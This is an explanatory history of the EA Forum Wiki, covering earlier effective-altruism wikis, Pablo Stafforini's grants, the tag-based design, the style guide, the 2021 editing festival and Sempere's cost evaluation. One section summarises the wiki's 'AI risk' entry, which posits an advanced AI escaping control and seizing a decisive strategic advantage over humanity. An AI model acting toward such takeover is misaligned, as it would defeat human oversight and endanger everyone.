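# The EA Forum Wiki: Pablo Stafforini's encyclopedia of effective altruism

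## Why an encyclopedia was proposed, and the first grant in 2020

The EA Forum Wiki is an online encyclopedia of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and then do it. Reducing the risk from artificial intelligence is one of the movement's main causes, so the wiki has entries on AI risk concepts as well as on wild animal suffering, decision theory and the economist Abhijit Banerjee. Pablo Stafforini, a long-time Wikipedia editor, began writing it in 2020. Since early 2021 its entries have been part of the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where anyone with an account can edit them.

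The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the forum on software from LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Two grant funds paid for Stafforini's work. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) tries to reduce global catastrophic risks, especially those from AI. In the fund's *September 2020* (2020), its managers explained that they had an advantage in funding individual researchers and small projects, which other donors find hard to reach. The EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) pays for services that the whole movement shares.

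### Research debt and the case for summaries

Writing an encyclopedia like this is a form of distillation, which means rewriting existing research to make it shorter, clearer or easier to find, without adding new results. The usual argument for paying people to do this comes from *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay in the online journal Distill. Chris Olah had helped start the journal to publish only unusually clear explanations of existing results, as he discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*.

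Olah and Carter borrowed the image of debt from programming. Programmers who take shortcuts finish sooner but leave messy code that makes later work harder, a problem they call technical debt. Researchers run up a similar debt when they publish an idea in whatever form it first took and move on, leaving every newcomer to digest it alone. Lizka (2022), in *Distillation and research debt*, shared the essay with EA Forum readers and listed some forms the debt takes, including poor exposition and bad notation.

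If explaining an idea takes effort *a* and each of *N* readers needs effort *b* to understand it, the total effort is roughly *a + bN*. Extra work on the explanation is therefore worthwhile whenever it cuts *b* by more than one *N*th of what it adds to *a*. Olah's average blog post had more than 100,000 readers, and saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours in all. An encyclopedia entry can be worthwhile with far fewer readers. If it takes ten hours to write and spares each reader ten minutes of searching, sixty readers together save as much time as the writer spent.

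An entry saves time only for readers who would otherwise have done the searching themselves. Sempere (2021) argued in *External Evaluation of the EA Wiki* that Wikipedia has so many readers that most of the effort put into it is probably justified, whereas a small, specialist wiki could contain a good review of a topic on which no researcher needs one. The case for distillation therefore depends on demand, which is hard to check before the entries exist.

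Olah and Carter would also have given a lone encyclopedist some reason to hesitate. They thought that one person writing a textbook could not clear a field's research debt, because nobody has the energy to rework every idea from scratch. They also thought that explaining an idea well can take as much understanding as discovering it. A short entry with a definition and a reading list is more modest. It mostly helps people find the research, and they still have to do much of the work of understanding it.

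### Earlier attempts

By 2020 members of the movement had been trying to build a reference work for at least five years. Volunteers started a wiki on Wikia, a hosting service that carried advertisements, and in October 2015 moved it to EA Hub, a website for the movement's members and local groups. In *Announcing the new EA Wiki*, Bruylant (2015) hoped it would summarise every important topic, cause and organisation, link to the best posts and discussions elsewhere, and be kept current by its users. The upkeep did not last, and a later reader commented under the announcement to report a broken link and ask whether the wiki still existed. Stanley revived it at a new address and cut much of the old text as out of date (*Bored at home?*, 2020). People who discussed the revival in early 2020 noted that the import had yielded "little usable content" (*Local EA Wiki Discussion*).

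CEA had meanwhile made an attempt with paid staff. Its research team spent a month or two on EA Concepts, which the Centre for Effective Altruism (2016) described as "somewhere between a reading list, an encyclopedia, and a textbook". It consisted of short articles arranged in a tree of topics. The team wanted to provide an easy reference for important ideas, show newcomers where to start, and clarify how the different branches of research fitted together.

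The first readers liked the aim better than the site. In the forum thread on the Centre for Effective Altruism's *A new reference site*, one objected that visitors had to click through the tree before they saw any content, and that the abstract material on idealised decision-making had little bearing on what anyone in the movement did. Another did not know where to go on the site and felt inclined to leave. A third pointed out that the article on expected value was wrong to cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a reason to maximise expected value. The theorem shows that a rational agent maximises the expectation of *some* measure of value, but not that this measure rises in proportion to, say, years of good life, so it gives no reason to be risk-neutral in the economist's sense. The article's author agreed that the text was likely to mislead and revised it, then revised it again because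 the reader was still not satisfied. This was a lot of expert attention for one short article, and a full encyclopedia needs hundreds of articles.

EA Concepts stalled for roughly that reason. Gertler (2021), in *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*, wrote on CEA's behalf that the organisation had made the project a lower priority and never returned to it, mostly because writing and maintaining even a nearly complete list of concepts takes so much time and energy. According to Sempere, about 32,000 words of its text ended up in the later wiki.

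PriorityWiki launched in June 2018. In *Announcing PriorityWiki*, Hurford and Davis (2018) worried that researchers kept repeating one another's work because nobody could remember where the earlier studies were. Their site sorted possible interventions by cause and linked to existing reviews from charity evaluators and other research groups. Anyone could edit it without logging in.

When PriorityWiki launched, there was already a Cause Prioritization Wiki, whose host commented that it was not dead. Another commenter had found other abandoned projects of the same type and described their shared problem: "For readers, you need writers, but for writers, you need readers." Several people wanted the competing wikis to merge, since none had contributors to spare. In December 2018 a forum user asked whether anything had happened on PriorityWiki since its launch. Early in January 2019 another user,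 Milan Griffes, guessed that it would fall into disrepair within 6 to 18 months, and about three weeks later reported that it already seemed to have been "deprioritized". *Rethink Priorities Plans for 2019* (Hurford and Davis, 2018), from the founders' own research organisation, listed the wiki among the past year's work but not among the projects for the next.

Two more attempts came from the community around LessWrong. The site had long kept a wiki beside its forum, but there is little evidence of how it fared. In 2022, a commenter on *Announcing the Forecasting Wiki* asked who had ever read its articles, clearly expecting the answer to be nobody. The second attempt, Arbital, is better documented. According to Alexei Andreev's *Arbital postmortem*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, proposed the idea to him in 2014. It was meant to be a better Wikipedia, beginning with explanations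 of mathematics. Andreev wrote in *What's up with Arbital?* that the team could not find enough people willing to spend the time on good explanations. They turned to hosting debates, which did not work either. Yudkowsky kept writing about AI alignment there, so the platform did suit at least one prolific author.

Nobody seems to have studied these failures together, and what is known comes mostly from founders' recollections and passing comments, but the failures look alike. Volunteers wrote less than the founders had hoped, paid staff moved on to other work, and software problems seldom stopped a project. Ben West, who took part in the early-2020 discussion, thought that the hard part of a new wiki would be getting people to engage with it, and that it might be worth the technical trouble to build one into the EA Forum, which already had readers. This would help the wiki find an audience,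 but it would still need someone to keep writing before it had one.

### The grant of April 2020

Stafforini applied to the Long-Term Future Fund for $17,000 over six months to write the preliminary content of an encyclopedia of effective altruism. The fund approved the grant in April 2020. Only two of the twelve grants listed for that round were smaller. Jonas Vollmer, an adviser to the fund, made the case for the grant in the fund's *April 2020* (2020), and the fund's managers adopted his case as their own.

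Vollmer expected three benefits from an encyclopedia. Members of the movement could learn its ideas more easily, introduce them to newcomers, and find the publications on a given topic, which were scattered across journals, blogs, research agendas and websites. The first two benefits help bring people in, while only the third helps research directly. An entry can help bring people in even if every specialist already knows what it contains.

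The managers were sceptical at first because they doubted that the encyclopedia would be maintained. They knew that earlier encyclopedias had faded, and Stafforini had not explained in his application how he would carry out the project or who would maintain it. Vollmer sent him follow-up questions and suggested that he approach CEA, so that the new text could update or replace EA Concepts instead of becoming another abandoned website. The answers reduced Vollmer's scepticism "substantially", though he still put the chance of good long-term maintenance at only 35%. He thought that was high enough to make the project worth trying at that cost.

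Much of the argument for the grant rested on Stafforini himself. He had managed EA Concepts and been one of its main authors, had edited many of the Wikipedia articles related to effective altruism, and had worked as a research assistant on *Doing Good Better*, Will MacAskill's book about the movement. Having met him, Vollmer also thought he was unusually well read in the relevant literature and unlikely to give a one-sided account of subjects he felt strongly about. This is good evidence that he could write the entries, but weaker evidence that anyone would maintain them, since the owner of EA Concepts had stopped developing it, even though Vollmer considered it the most successful EA encyclopedia so far.

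Replying to a doubtful reader under Gertler's post in 2021, Stafforini wrote that his main worry before applying had been that similar wikis had failed. He had already spent a few months trying to do the job through Wikipedia itself, with disappointing results. He decided to try anyway because a few months of writing would teach him more than further thought could, the sum was modest, and no other project excited him at the time. He also suspected, from his years on Wikipedia, that he could stay motivated by this sort of work for longer than his predecessors had.

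Stafforini called the experiment a success because he had produced more than he had promised and enjoyed it more than he expected. Max Daniel, who assessed the next application for the EAIF, put the output at 80,000 words in six months. This showed that one paid writer would keep going for half a year, which had been in doubt after Arbital, but it was very little evidence of demand because the wiki opened on the forum only afterwards. Daniel thought there might have been a case for writing less and showing some of it to readers sooner.

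The EA Infrastructure Fund then made two more grants. Its report *May 2021* (Daniel, 2021) covers the first, and *September-December 2021* (Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2022) covers the second.

| Fund | Amount | Period covered | Payout | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTFF | $17,000 | 6 months | April 2020 | Writing the first entries |
| EAIF | $34,200 | 6 months | April 2021 | About 55% salary for Stafforini, the rest for assistants and contractors |
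| EAIF | $31,300 | 5 months | By January 2022 | 80% of Stafforini's time on the wiki, 20% on exploring other projects |
| Total | $82,500 | 17 months | | |

The LTFF made the first grant, which its own report lists among its grants for April 2020, but some accounts credit the EAIF. Gertler wrote that an EAIF grant funded the initial set of articles. Daniel correctly described the 2021 award as a renewal of a $17,000 LTFF grant, but a few paragraphs later he referred to Stafforini's "previous EAIF grant". Sempere's total of $51,200 is correct but covers only the first two grants.

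## How the entries were written and joined to the forum's tags in 2021

Stafforini spent the six months of his first grant writing text that forum users could not yet read. The forum already had tags, labels that users attach to posts so that others can find everything on a topic. In March 2021 Aaron Gertler, who worked on the forum at CEA, wrote in *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* that CEA would turn these tags into the encyclopedia that would hold Stafforini's text.

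### How a tag became an entry

Each tag had a page with space for a description above a list of the posts that had the tag. Under the new plan, the description became an encyclopedia entry. A reader who clicked the tag "AI risk" under a post would find a short introduction to AI risk, followed by the posts that users had tagged with it. The software hid the end of long entries behind a "read more" link so that readers could get to the list easily. Any user could edit the entry, add the tag to another post, or vote on how well it fit a post that already had it.

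Gertler thought this gave the wiki an advantage over a separate website, because the list of posts would keep growing without work from the editors. Users had already tagged more than 80% of the posts that scored at least 25 in the forum's voting system. If several new posts overturn the usual view of a topic, they appear on the page as soon as someone tags them, but an editor still has to read them and change the summary above the list.

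Some tags, such as "EA London Update", were useful labels, but there was nothing to write about them in an encyclopedia. Other topics, such as the economist Abhijit Banerjee, were too narrow to be useful labels. Gertler marked these entries "wiki only", so readers could find them through the forum's search but could not attach them to posts. Stafforini had also written entries on topics that already had a tag under another name, such as "Meat Alternatives" and "Animal Product Alternatives". The team merged each pair into one page that kept material from both.

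Users could create new tags themselves. Gertler passed on a rule of thumb from LessWrong that a tag should have three high-quality posts, preferably by two or more authors. Under a later version of this rule in the EA Wiki's FAQ, a topic probably deserved an entry if it could label at least three existing posts.

Like this rule and the forum's software, the idea of having articles double as tags came from LessWrong, as the *Effective Altruism Wiki FAQ* acknowledges. Gertler expected to import more features from LessWrong, including a way to mark entries as stubs. This approach gave CEA a working wiki with little effort, but the pages still looked and behaved like tags.

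Gertler admitted that this could "feel weird at times", and some users were lost. One had looked for the wiki's content in two likely places without finding it. A commenter in the same exchange thought it fundamentally confusing to present encyclopedia pages as modified tags, and proposed treating the page as basic and tagging as one of its uses. Gertler replied that the team had settled on that definition over the weekend and would try to build it into the site, where every entry's web address still contained the word "tag".

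### Stubs first

Stafforini began on the forum with about 150 one-sentence stubs, so that other editors would have something to work from, and then expanded them. Months later he said he was still prioritizing breadth, because he thought several one-paragraph entries were worth more at that stage than fewer long ones. By then the wiki had only one or two dozen entries of medium length.

Stafforini estimated that the wiki held about 115,000 words in September 2021, according to Sempere's evaluation. Stafforini had written 65,000 of them, 32,000 came from EA Concepts, and volunteers had contributed 18,000. A contributor counted about 500 tags on the forum that year, which would make the average entry about 230 words long.

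The 65,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the 80,000 words that Daniel, in the EA Infrastructure Fund's report, credited to the first six months alone, and neither source explains the gap. Possibly, because Stafforini drafted entries in his private notes, which came to more than 200,000 words, and copied them to the wiki afterwards, the fund may have counted drafts that had not reached the site. That would also explain why he opened with 150 single-sentence entries when he had already written so much.

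### The style guide

Stafforini and the forum team based the EA Wiki's Style Guide on Wikipedia's manual of style. They did not expect contributors to learn the guide before editing, since they preferred good text in the wrong format to no text.

An entry has a short title, normally in the singular, such as "existential risk". The first sentence defines the topic and repeats the title in bold. A summary follows, then the body in sections, and up to three closing lists: further reading, external links and related entries. Editors link a term to its entry when it comes up, but don't link it again within the next few paragraphs.

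Links to other websites may appear only in footnotes and the closing lists. While the guide was new, one contributor objected to this rule and suggested allowing links to Wikipedia. Wikipedia can rely on internal links because it has more than six million articles in English, but an editor of this wiki who used an unfamiliar term would usually find no entry to link to. Stafforini resisted because he wanted to follow scholarly practice wherever the drawbacks were small. The wiki covered speculative subjects that universities and newspapers often neglected or did not respect, and he thought a conventional appearance would help readers take it seriously.

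The same contributor doubted that the wiki needed its own citation format when so many existed. Stafforini had spent a few days looking through existing formats and liked none of them, and his assistant had already put most of the references into the new one. He kept the new format, but told editors to supply only enough detail to identify a work and leave the formatting to the assistant. In the early FAQ, references consisted of an author and year in the text and a bibliography at the end. The editors later changed to numbered footnotes.

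The rules on tone came from a dispute over a sentence in the entry on Carl Shulman, a researcher. A contributor asked for something like Wikipedia's neutrality policy, and Stafforini removed the sentence and added a section to the guide. Editors may describe other people's value judgements but must not endorse them. On controversial questions, they should give the main views and the evidence and arguments for each. They should state a claim as fact only if nobody with "reasonable epistemic standards" would dispute it, and they should not present such a claim as mere opinion. The guide does not define reasonable standards, so on a subject such as AI risk, where well-informed people disagree widely, an editor has to decide whose objections count.

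### An example: "AI risk"

The EA Wiki entry *AI risk*, as Stafforini left it on 8 January 2022, has about 200 words of text. It first defines an AI risk as a catastrophic or existential risk that arises from the creation of advanced AI. The next two sentences describe the good that AI might do, including help with other risks.

The argument takes up one paragraph. AI systems sometimes surprise people, but most are limited to narrow tasks, such as playing Go or saving power in a data centre. A system that reasoned at least as well as people in all areas might be hard to interfere with. If its behaviour also failed to reflect human values, it could be dangerous. It might use its intelligence to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, and so threaten humanity's existence. The last sentence adds that none of this requires the machine to be conscious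 or to wish anyone harm.

That last sentence is probably the most useful one for a newcomer, because it corrects a very common misunderstanding. But the paragraph says only that the machine's behaviour is incompatible with human well-being "for some reason", without explaining what the reason might be. Much of the dispute about AI risk is over why a system that people built for their own purposes would end up working against them. The entry also includes no objections and no estimates of how likely the danger is or when it might arrive. Its argument covers only a machine that escapes control, although its definition also includes people who use AI to do harm.

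The entry reads like older text and may well come from EA Concepts. Its examples seem to refer to results DeepMind announced in 2016, and its reading list has the short annotations typical of EA Concepts. The remark that AI systems are narrow "at the moment" has no date, although under the style guide editors should write "As of January 2021" or similar.

The reading list has five works from 2014 to 2019, beginning with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. All have a one-line description except the second, Paul Christiano's essay "What failure looks like". This is a pity, because Christiano argues there that catastrophe would probably not come from one machine suddenly seizing a decisive advantage, and a newcomer gets no warning that he disputes the story just told. The only related entry is "AI safety".

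The tagged posts appeared below this text, and there were 21 of them by 24 January 2022. Some supply what the text leaves out. Joe Carlsmith's draft report on power-seeking AI works through the missing step at length, and Richard Ngo's "Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety" separates several cases for concern that the entry combines or omits. The list also included a short story from a writing contest and an advertisement for a research job. A reader who knew the field could quickly pick out the good posts, but a newcomer would have only the titles and scores to go by.

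Many entries were shorter. The whole text of EA Wiki's *AI takeoff*, last edited in March 2022, is one sentence defining a takeoff as a hypothesised period in which an advanced AI acquires superhuman intellectual capacity. The entry doesn't explain the disagreement over the definition, but one of its two recommended readings is a collection of competing definitions. Stafforini also wrote longer entries, such as EA Wiki's *AI race*, whose March 2023 version has nine footnotes and sections on terminology, on a mathematical model of rival teams that neglect safety to win, and on the danger of publicising such races.

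### Whether to use Wikipedia instead

An anonymous commenter under Gertler's announcement asked why the movement needed its own encyclopedia when it could improve Wikipedia. Wikipedia had far more readers and volunteers, and had articles in many languages. Outsiders would also edit the text, so the movement's ideas would have to appear alongside opposing ones. Gertler accepted most of these advantages. An encyclopedia edited almost entirely by people who share a worldview does lose some outside criticism, and an unsympathetic editor might have added the objections missing from "AI risk".

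The main argument on the other side concerned notability, Wikipedia's requirement that independent sources have covered a subject before it gets an article. The anonymous commenter thought this rule was about 90% an advantage, because it would keep out the entries most likely to go stale and because anyone who wanted these ideas to reach the mainstream would eventually have to convince outsiders of their importance.

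Stafforini, who had edited Wikipedia for 17 years, was certain that patient philanthropy, the idea of investing money now in order to give more effectively later, failed Wikipedia's notability standard. He took this as a sign that the standard was wrong for a specialist wiki. Another commenter doubted that an entry on the idea would go stale, and pointed out that most of the work of making an idea notable happens outside Wikipedia, when people publish papers, found organisations and attract press coverage. Those people could use an encyclopedia in the meantime. The commenter seems right. How fast an entry dates depends on its content, and a definition of patient philanthropy can stay accurate for much longer than a famous charity's staff list.

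Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, was a better example for the commenter's argument. It was important to the movement and notable enough for Wikipedia, but had no article there. Gertler agreed that there was plenty of such work to do there. The obstacle here was a shortage of people willing to write for Wikipedia, which a separate wiki would not fix.

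CEA wanted to be able to pay for good entries, but Wikipedia restricts paid editing. Gertler recalled that Vipul Naik had sponsored Wikipedia articles on subjects related to effective altruism until the site's moderators banned his top editor and halted the effort. Because Stafforini was paid to write the wiki, CEA could not simply have moved his work to Wikipedia. Gertler also thought that newcomers found Wikipedia unwelcoming, and that an article on Russia, for example, would be more useful to effective altruists if it were written for them than any version Wikipedia would allow.

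Stafforini had also spent months trying Wikipedia first, with disappointing results. He did not describe what had gone wrong, so this is weak evidence, but the anonymous commenter found it telling and deferred to his experience on notability. Stafforini did not think less of Wikipedia. He considered full-time work on its coverage of effective altruism one of the most valuable things a competent person in the movement could do, and he was writing a guide for volunteers with Darius Meissner. He objected only to making Wikipedia the home of a *comprehensive* encyclopedia of the subject.

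### Hours of upkeep

The anonymous commenter was more worried about maintenance. Gertler had guessed that without paid staff the wiki would need 15 to 20 hours of volunteer time a month, enough for a few dozen small edits and a couple of substantial new entries. The commenter was "very confident" that this was too low. The internal wiki at the commenter's former employer had been immensely valuable but just as hard to maintain. Colleagues kept announcing that they would clean it up, and in the commenter's experience it stayed useful only if maintenance was part of somebody's job.

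Gertler had also worked with a company wiki and thought the comparison misleading. The company's pages could suddenly become wrong when someone changed a password or renamed a menu item, and these errors stopped people from working. An entry on longtermism or wild animal suffering might need expanding, he argued, but its text would rarely become false overnight. This is a fair point about definitions, but it applies less well to entries on organisations and active research. "AI risk", for example, contains a definition that should last, alongside a remark about the current state of AI that was bound to go out of date.

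At the low figure of 15 to 20 hours a month, Gertler explained, volunteers would look over many of the entries about once a year, skip others such as "decision theory", and check edits by ordinary forum users. Spread evenly over 500 entries, that time comes to between 22 and 29 minutes per entry per year. He expected such a wiki to decay somewhat and gain few new entries, but to remain good enough for a few dedicated people to revive. He said he would be very disappointed with that outcome.

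He suggested three hours per entry per year for a wiki that kept growing. For 500 entries, that is 1,500 hours a year, or 125 a month, which is most of a full-time job or an hour a week from about 29 volunteers. He was not confident in this number either, and neither he nor the commenter had measured how long it takes to keep an entry current. The two estimates differ by a factor of six to eight, mainly because they are for wikis of very different quality.

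Stafforini thought that one full-time writer, with CEA's help, would probably be enough to keep the wiki growing and draw in volunteers. He gave about a 65% chance that he would work on it full-time for at least five more years or find a suitable replacement. The commenter worried that CEA and the funds might not keep paying for years, given CEA's history of taking on too many projects, but was not worried about Stafforini's motivation, since CEA could hire somebody else. When Daniel approved the second grant, he too had a reservation about the wiki's future, wishing Stafforini had clearer ideas about how far to rely on paid writers or on volunteers.

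Stafforini later told Sempere that he could keep up with new research, but that this meant little because most entries were still stubs and only a small fraction had enough content to need updating. He said he might not have time once most of them had grown beyond stubs. Stafforini had funding for many more months, so Gertler put off detailed planning for a wiki run only by volunteers. Gertler turned to an editing festival that would show how many volunteers there were.

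## Who edited and read the wiki, and what the evaluation found, 2021 to early 2022

### The Editing Festival

Gertler ran the EA Forum Editing Festival for a month from 7 April 2021. A handful of people were doing nearly all the tagging and writing, and he hoped publicity would get others into the habit. Participants could tag old posts, expand the one-sentence stubs, or suggest a better layout for the page that listed the entries. He promised at least a dozen prizes from a pool of at least $5,000. Thirteen people won a total of $5,050, which CEA paid as donations to charities.

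Tagging went well during the festival. By one user's count, people applied about 30 tags on the day before the announcement and about 300 on the day after. In the first week of May they applied about 100 a day, roughly three times the rate in early April, before the rate fell back to its starting level. The drop was less of a problem because users had by then tagged every post with a score of 25 or more and nearly all of those with 20 to 24. Gertler estimated that the ordinary rate was enough to give each new post three or four tags.

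Views of the tag pages also rose, from about 4,400 between 1 January and 24 February to about 16,700 between 1 April and 24 May, and the average view lengthened from 56 seconds to 81. Total reading time therefore rose from about 68 hours to about 376. Some of the new visitors came from EA Concepts, because CEA had begun redirecting clicks on certain pages of the old site to the matching wiki entries. Gertler thought this explained only a small fraction of the change, but EA Concepts lost about 4,000 views while the wiki gained about 12,000, so it could explain as much as a third. Editors also had to open pages to work on them, and Gertler's figures do not separate their visits from other people's. Views of "Longtermism", the most visited tag, rose from 118 to 253, or fewer than five a day.

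Stafforini, his assistant Leonardo, and Michael Aird made almost all the edits. Aird, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, had contributed more words than anyone except Stafforini, and won the largest prize, $2,000. Hardly any newcomers wrote text for the wiki, but they were evidently willing to tag posts. Maria Shakhova, who had only ever written one comment on the forum, applied more than 800 tags and won $750.

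Gertler called the festival a "qualified success" but said he was disappointed with the editing. Stafforini had looked into other community wikis and concluded that most failures came from a lack of contributors. He and Gertler planned new incentives, including voting on individual edits, which LessWrong already had. Stafforini expected the votes to increase participation, but he later told Sempere that they did not seem to have made a difference.

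### Daniel's case for the second grant

The second grant went out in April 2021, before the results of the festival were known. In the EA Infrastructure Fund's report, Daniel gave most weight to newcomers. He had often met people, including some long-standing members, who complained that the movement had few standard sources or accessible summaries. A good wiki could provide both and help establish a shared vocabulary.

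Daniel also expected writing the entries to be useful. Anyone who writes one has to decide which works on a topic matter most, what they show and which points are disputed, and little of that judgement was public. He also thought that many members wanted a concrete way to contribute but could not find one, and that students and professionals might enjoy editing the wiki in their spare time.

Daniel's largest reservation was that similar projects had a poor record, and he wished Stafforini had analysed the earlier failures and explained why this wiki might be different. He was less sure of Stafforini as a strategist than as a writer, but found him open to criticism and easy to talk to about these questions. A forum user replied that Daniel's list of failures left out LessWrong's new tagging wiki, which people were actively editing and which was the closest model for this one. Daniel had not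 known about it and agreed that leaving it out was an oversight.

Before renewing the grant again, Daniel wanted to see a more developed strategy, figures on how much people used the wiki, and the quality of what volunteers wrote. He also wanted to discuss who should pay for the wiki in the long run, and whether it would eventually work best without paid contributors.

### Sempere's evaluation

Stafforini and Daniel commissioned an outside evaluation from the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, where Sempere was a researcher, and the EAIF paid for it. Both men reviewed the text before Sempere published it in December 2021, and Aird, the wiki's most active volunteer, commented on it. Sempere started out sceptical of the wiki, if not hostile to it, though this arrangement might have favoured a friendly verdict. He used the forum often and found the tags useful, but had otherwise hardly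 touched the entries. Stafforini's motivation was low when he agreed to publication.

Sempere first counted the money and hours spent on the wiki, and the words, views and reading time that resulted. He then asked whether it had produced the two benefits the funds had hoped for, better-organised research and an easier way into the movement. He had no direct measure of either, so here he had to rely on his own judgement.

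For the editing, Sempere counted the wiki edits of about 140 people who had taken part in the festival.

| Participant | Edits | Share of all edits counted |
|---|---|---|
| Pablo Stafforini | 2,142 | 67% |
| Michael Aird | 734 | 23% |
| "evelynciara" | 49 | 2% |
| 33 others who edited | 250 | 8% |
| About 106 others | 0 | 0% |

These figures cover only festival participants, so they leave out Leonardo, whom Gertler had named as one of the three main editors, and anyone else who edited the wiki without joining the festival. They also give a corrected comma the same weight as a new entry. Still, a fuller count seems very unlikely to show a broad community of editors. Most of the people who did edit were experienced forum users, which is evidence against Daniel's hope that the wiki would give newer members something to do. Sempere added that newcomers without a wiki to edit could write posts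 and comments instead, probably with similar benefits.

The cost per word depends heavily on which words one counts. Sempere calculated it from the $51,200 in the first two grants, including the part that went to assistants.

| Words counted | Number | Cost per word |
|---|---|---|
| Stafforini's notes, including unpublished text | 200,000 | $0.26 |
| All text on the wiki | 115,000 | $0.45 |
| All text except what came from EA Concepts | 83,000 | $0.62 |
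| Stafforini's published text | 65,000 | $0.79 |

The grants did not pay for the text from EA Concepts, so $0.45 a word understates the cost. Sempere thought the work inexpensive by the standards of similar trades. At $0.79 a word, it cost less than senior ghostwriters, who charge a dollar or more, but more than experienced freelancers, whom his own list put at about $0.30. The grants also paid for merging duplicate entries, formatting references and answering other editors. Price per word is an odd measure for an encyclopedia of short entries, because much of the effort goes into choosing what to leave out.

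Each view had cost about $0.75. Sempere estimated the same cost per view for his own writing and about $0.10 for Robert Miles's YouTube videos explaining AI safety.

### Hours of work and hours of reading

Stafforini told Sempere that he normally worked 35 hours a week, but that this had recently dropped to 20, perhaps because of burnout and a feeling that people did not appreciate the wiki. That comes to between 1,040 and 1,800 hours a year. Ben West of CEA reported that the wiki had 65,000 views and 1,800 hours of engagement in the year to 1 October 2021, so readers together had spent about as much time on it as its main author. Sempere counted this against the project because he considered an hour of Stafforini's time more valuable than an hour of the readers', since Stafforini was very experienced and they were probably more junior.

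The figure for readers is less certain than it sounds. Sempere also had Google Analytics data for the same year, which showed 68,627 views averaging 1 minute 17 seconds. He gave the total as 1,016 hours, but multiplying the views by the average time gives about 1,468. He also described his total as roughly the same as West's figure, which is 77% higher.

Google Analytics may have caused the gap. At the time, it calculated the time spent on a page from when the visitor opened the next one, so it could not time the last page of a visit and left those views out of the average. If 31% of the views were last pages, the other 47,500, at an average of 77 seconds, would add up to 1,016 hours. The higher total of 1,468 hours would then be right only if people stayed as long on their last page as on the others. Sempere does not explain the number and may have made a mistake. He had already replaced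 an earlier set of figures after a CEA employee noticed that they implied almost every forum user had visited the wiki.

Each hour of Stafforini's work corresponded to between 0.6 and 1.7 hours of reading, depending on the figures used. The annual total probably understates how much people used the wiki once it was running, because the year it covers began months before his text appeared on the forum. Views averaged 188 a day over the whole year, compared with about 309 a day in April and May 2021.

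Sempere roughly estimated that the EA Forum as a whole produced about seven hours of engagement for each hour its team worked, with a range of 3 to 13. The figure fell to about two when he shared the credit with the forum's unpaid authors and with others such as LessWrong's programmers. The wiki still looks weak by comparison, though not by an enormous margin.

### Two verdicts

Sempere concluded that the case for the wiki as a way to organise research "probably does not check out, or does not check out yet". On building the movement, he found that the festival had mostly failed to create a lasting habit of editing. The wiki's output so far did not justify its cost, and the case for it rested almost entirely on later years, when the forum would have more users and the entries more content.

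He considered two reactions to this. One was to become more pessimistic, since low participation suggested nobody urgently needed a wiki. The other was to keep the same opinion, because everyone had known that such projects are hard and take years to succeed, and a slow first year was to be expected whether the wiki eventually succeeded or failed. He became more pessimistic mainly about Daniel's hopes for volunteers, and kept his opinion of the wiki as infrastructure for research. This seems reasonable, since the festival had tested whether members wanted to edit, whereas most entries were still too short to help researchers much.

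Sempere thought the wiki was probably worth funding, as long as funders kept tracking how much people used it. The forum had been doubling in size every year, and CEA seemed likely to keep investing in it.

Sempere thought Stafforini was well suited to the work, but that it was probably not the most valuable thing he could do. He suggested that original research or a job at an organisation such as Rethink Priorities might be better, though he conceded that a good encyclopedist would not necessarily be a good researcher. If Stafforini stayed, Sempere would be more excited to see him write longer entries or try related projects, such as a glossary or articles commissioned from experts, than keep adding stubs full-time.

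Sempere put this more gently in the evaluation's summary, writing that the wiki was not "the most ambitious project" open to Stafforini. One reader found the phrase too euphemistic and wanted Sempere to say outright that other likely options had higher expected value.

The two verdicts are compatible, because a funder with money to spare compares the wiki with other grant applications, while Stafforini had to compare it with everything else he could do with a year of his time.

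### What the comparison of hours misses

Sempere himself saw a weakness in the comparison, since people spend very little time on Google's search page, yet it saves them a great deal of time. Someone who reads the wiki idly for ten minutes adds twenty times as much to its engagement as a researcher who finds the right paper in 30 seconds. If Stafforini had improved an entry by halving its length without losing anything, its hours of engagement would probably have fallen.

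A commenter pointed out that the posts listed below an entry have the same effect. He might spend 20 seconds on the wiki page and 10 minutes on the articles it led him to, and the wiki's analytics would record only the 20 seconds. How much of the value of those 10 minutes was due to the wiki depends on whether he would have found equally good articles without it, which nobody had measured.

Another reader asked whether people would keep reading at the same rate once Stafforini stopped working. In a hypothetical case, a writer spends 1,800 hours on a wiki in one year and then stops, and people read it for 1,500 hours in that year and for 20% less in each year after. Over five years they read for about 5,040 hours, or 2.8 hours for every hour of writing. If readership halves every year instead, the total is about 2,900 hours and the ratio 1.6. If volunteers spend 20 hours a month on upkeep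 in the last four years, they add 960 hours of work, lowering the ratios to 1.8 and 1.1. Comparing reading and writing hours for only one year therefore undervalues entries that people keep reading, but by much less if the entries need regular upkeep.

None of this shows that the wiki saved people a lot of time. Sempere's hours are consistent with either a very useful reference work or one that people glance at on their way to something else. A survey could have shown which it was, and Aird had suggested asking forum users whether the entries had changed what they believed or did. Stafforini ran a short exploratory survey, but Sempere did not analyse the answers in depth and said only that they seemed all right so far.

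### The text or the list of posts

The commenter whose visits lasted 20 seconds valued the wiki mainly for its lists of posts. He doubted that volunteers could write a balanced summary of a subject as large as longtermism, and thought that good introductions usually come from one person with a point of view. He noted that even on Wikipedia, one or two editors often write most of a good article. He wanted every tag to have at least a one-line description, but was not sure that detailed entries were worth the work.

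This was a serious objection, because volunteers were already making the lists and the grants mostly paid for text. Stafforini replied that others had told him the same, including in his survey, and that the answer might decide whether the wiki should have paid contributors at all. He could not settle this yet because few entries were long enough to judge. He listed some of the longer ones, including "AI race" and "Astronomical waste", and asked readers whether they got more from them than they would from a one-line description and a reading list.

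There was some evidence that the wiki's text was useful. Aird told Sempere that he often sent entries to newcomers who could use them. Another user noticed that Google was showing the entry on iterated embryo selection as its featured answer for that term, which presumably helped people looking for a definition. But this evidence comes from only one keen editor and one entry. Sempere guessed that organisations such as Rethink Priorities might pay $100 to $500 a month to have their posts tagged and worked into a wiki. Even $500 a month is only $6,000 a year, compared with the wiki's cost of about $70,000.

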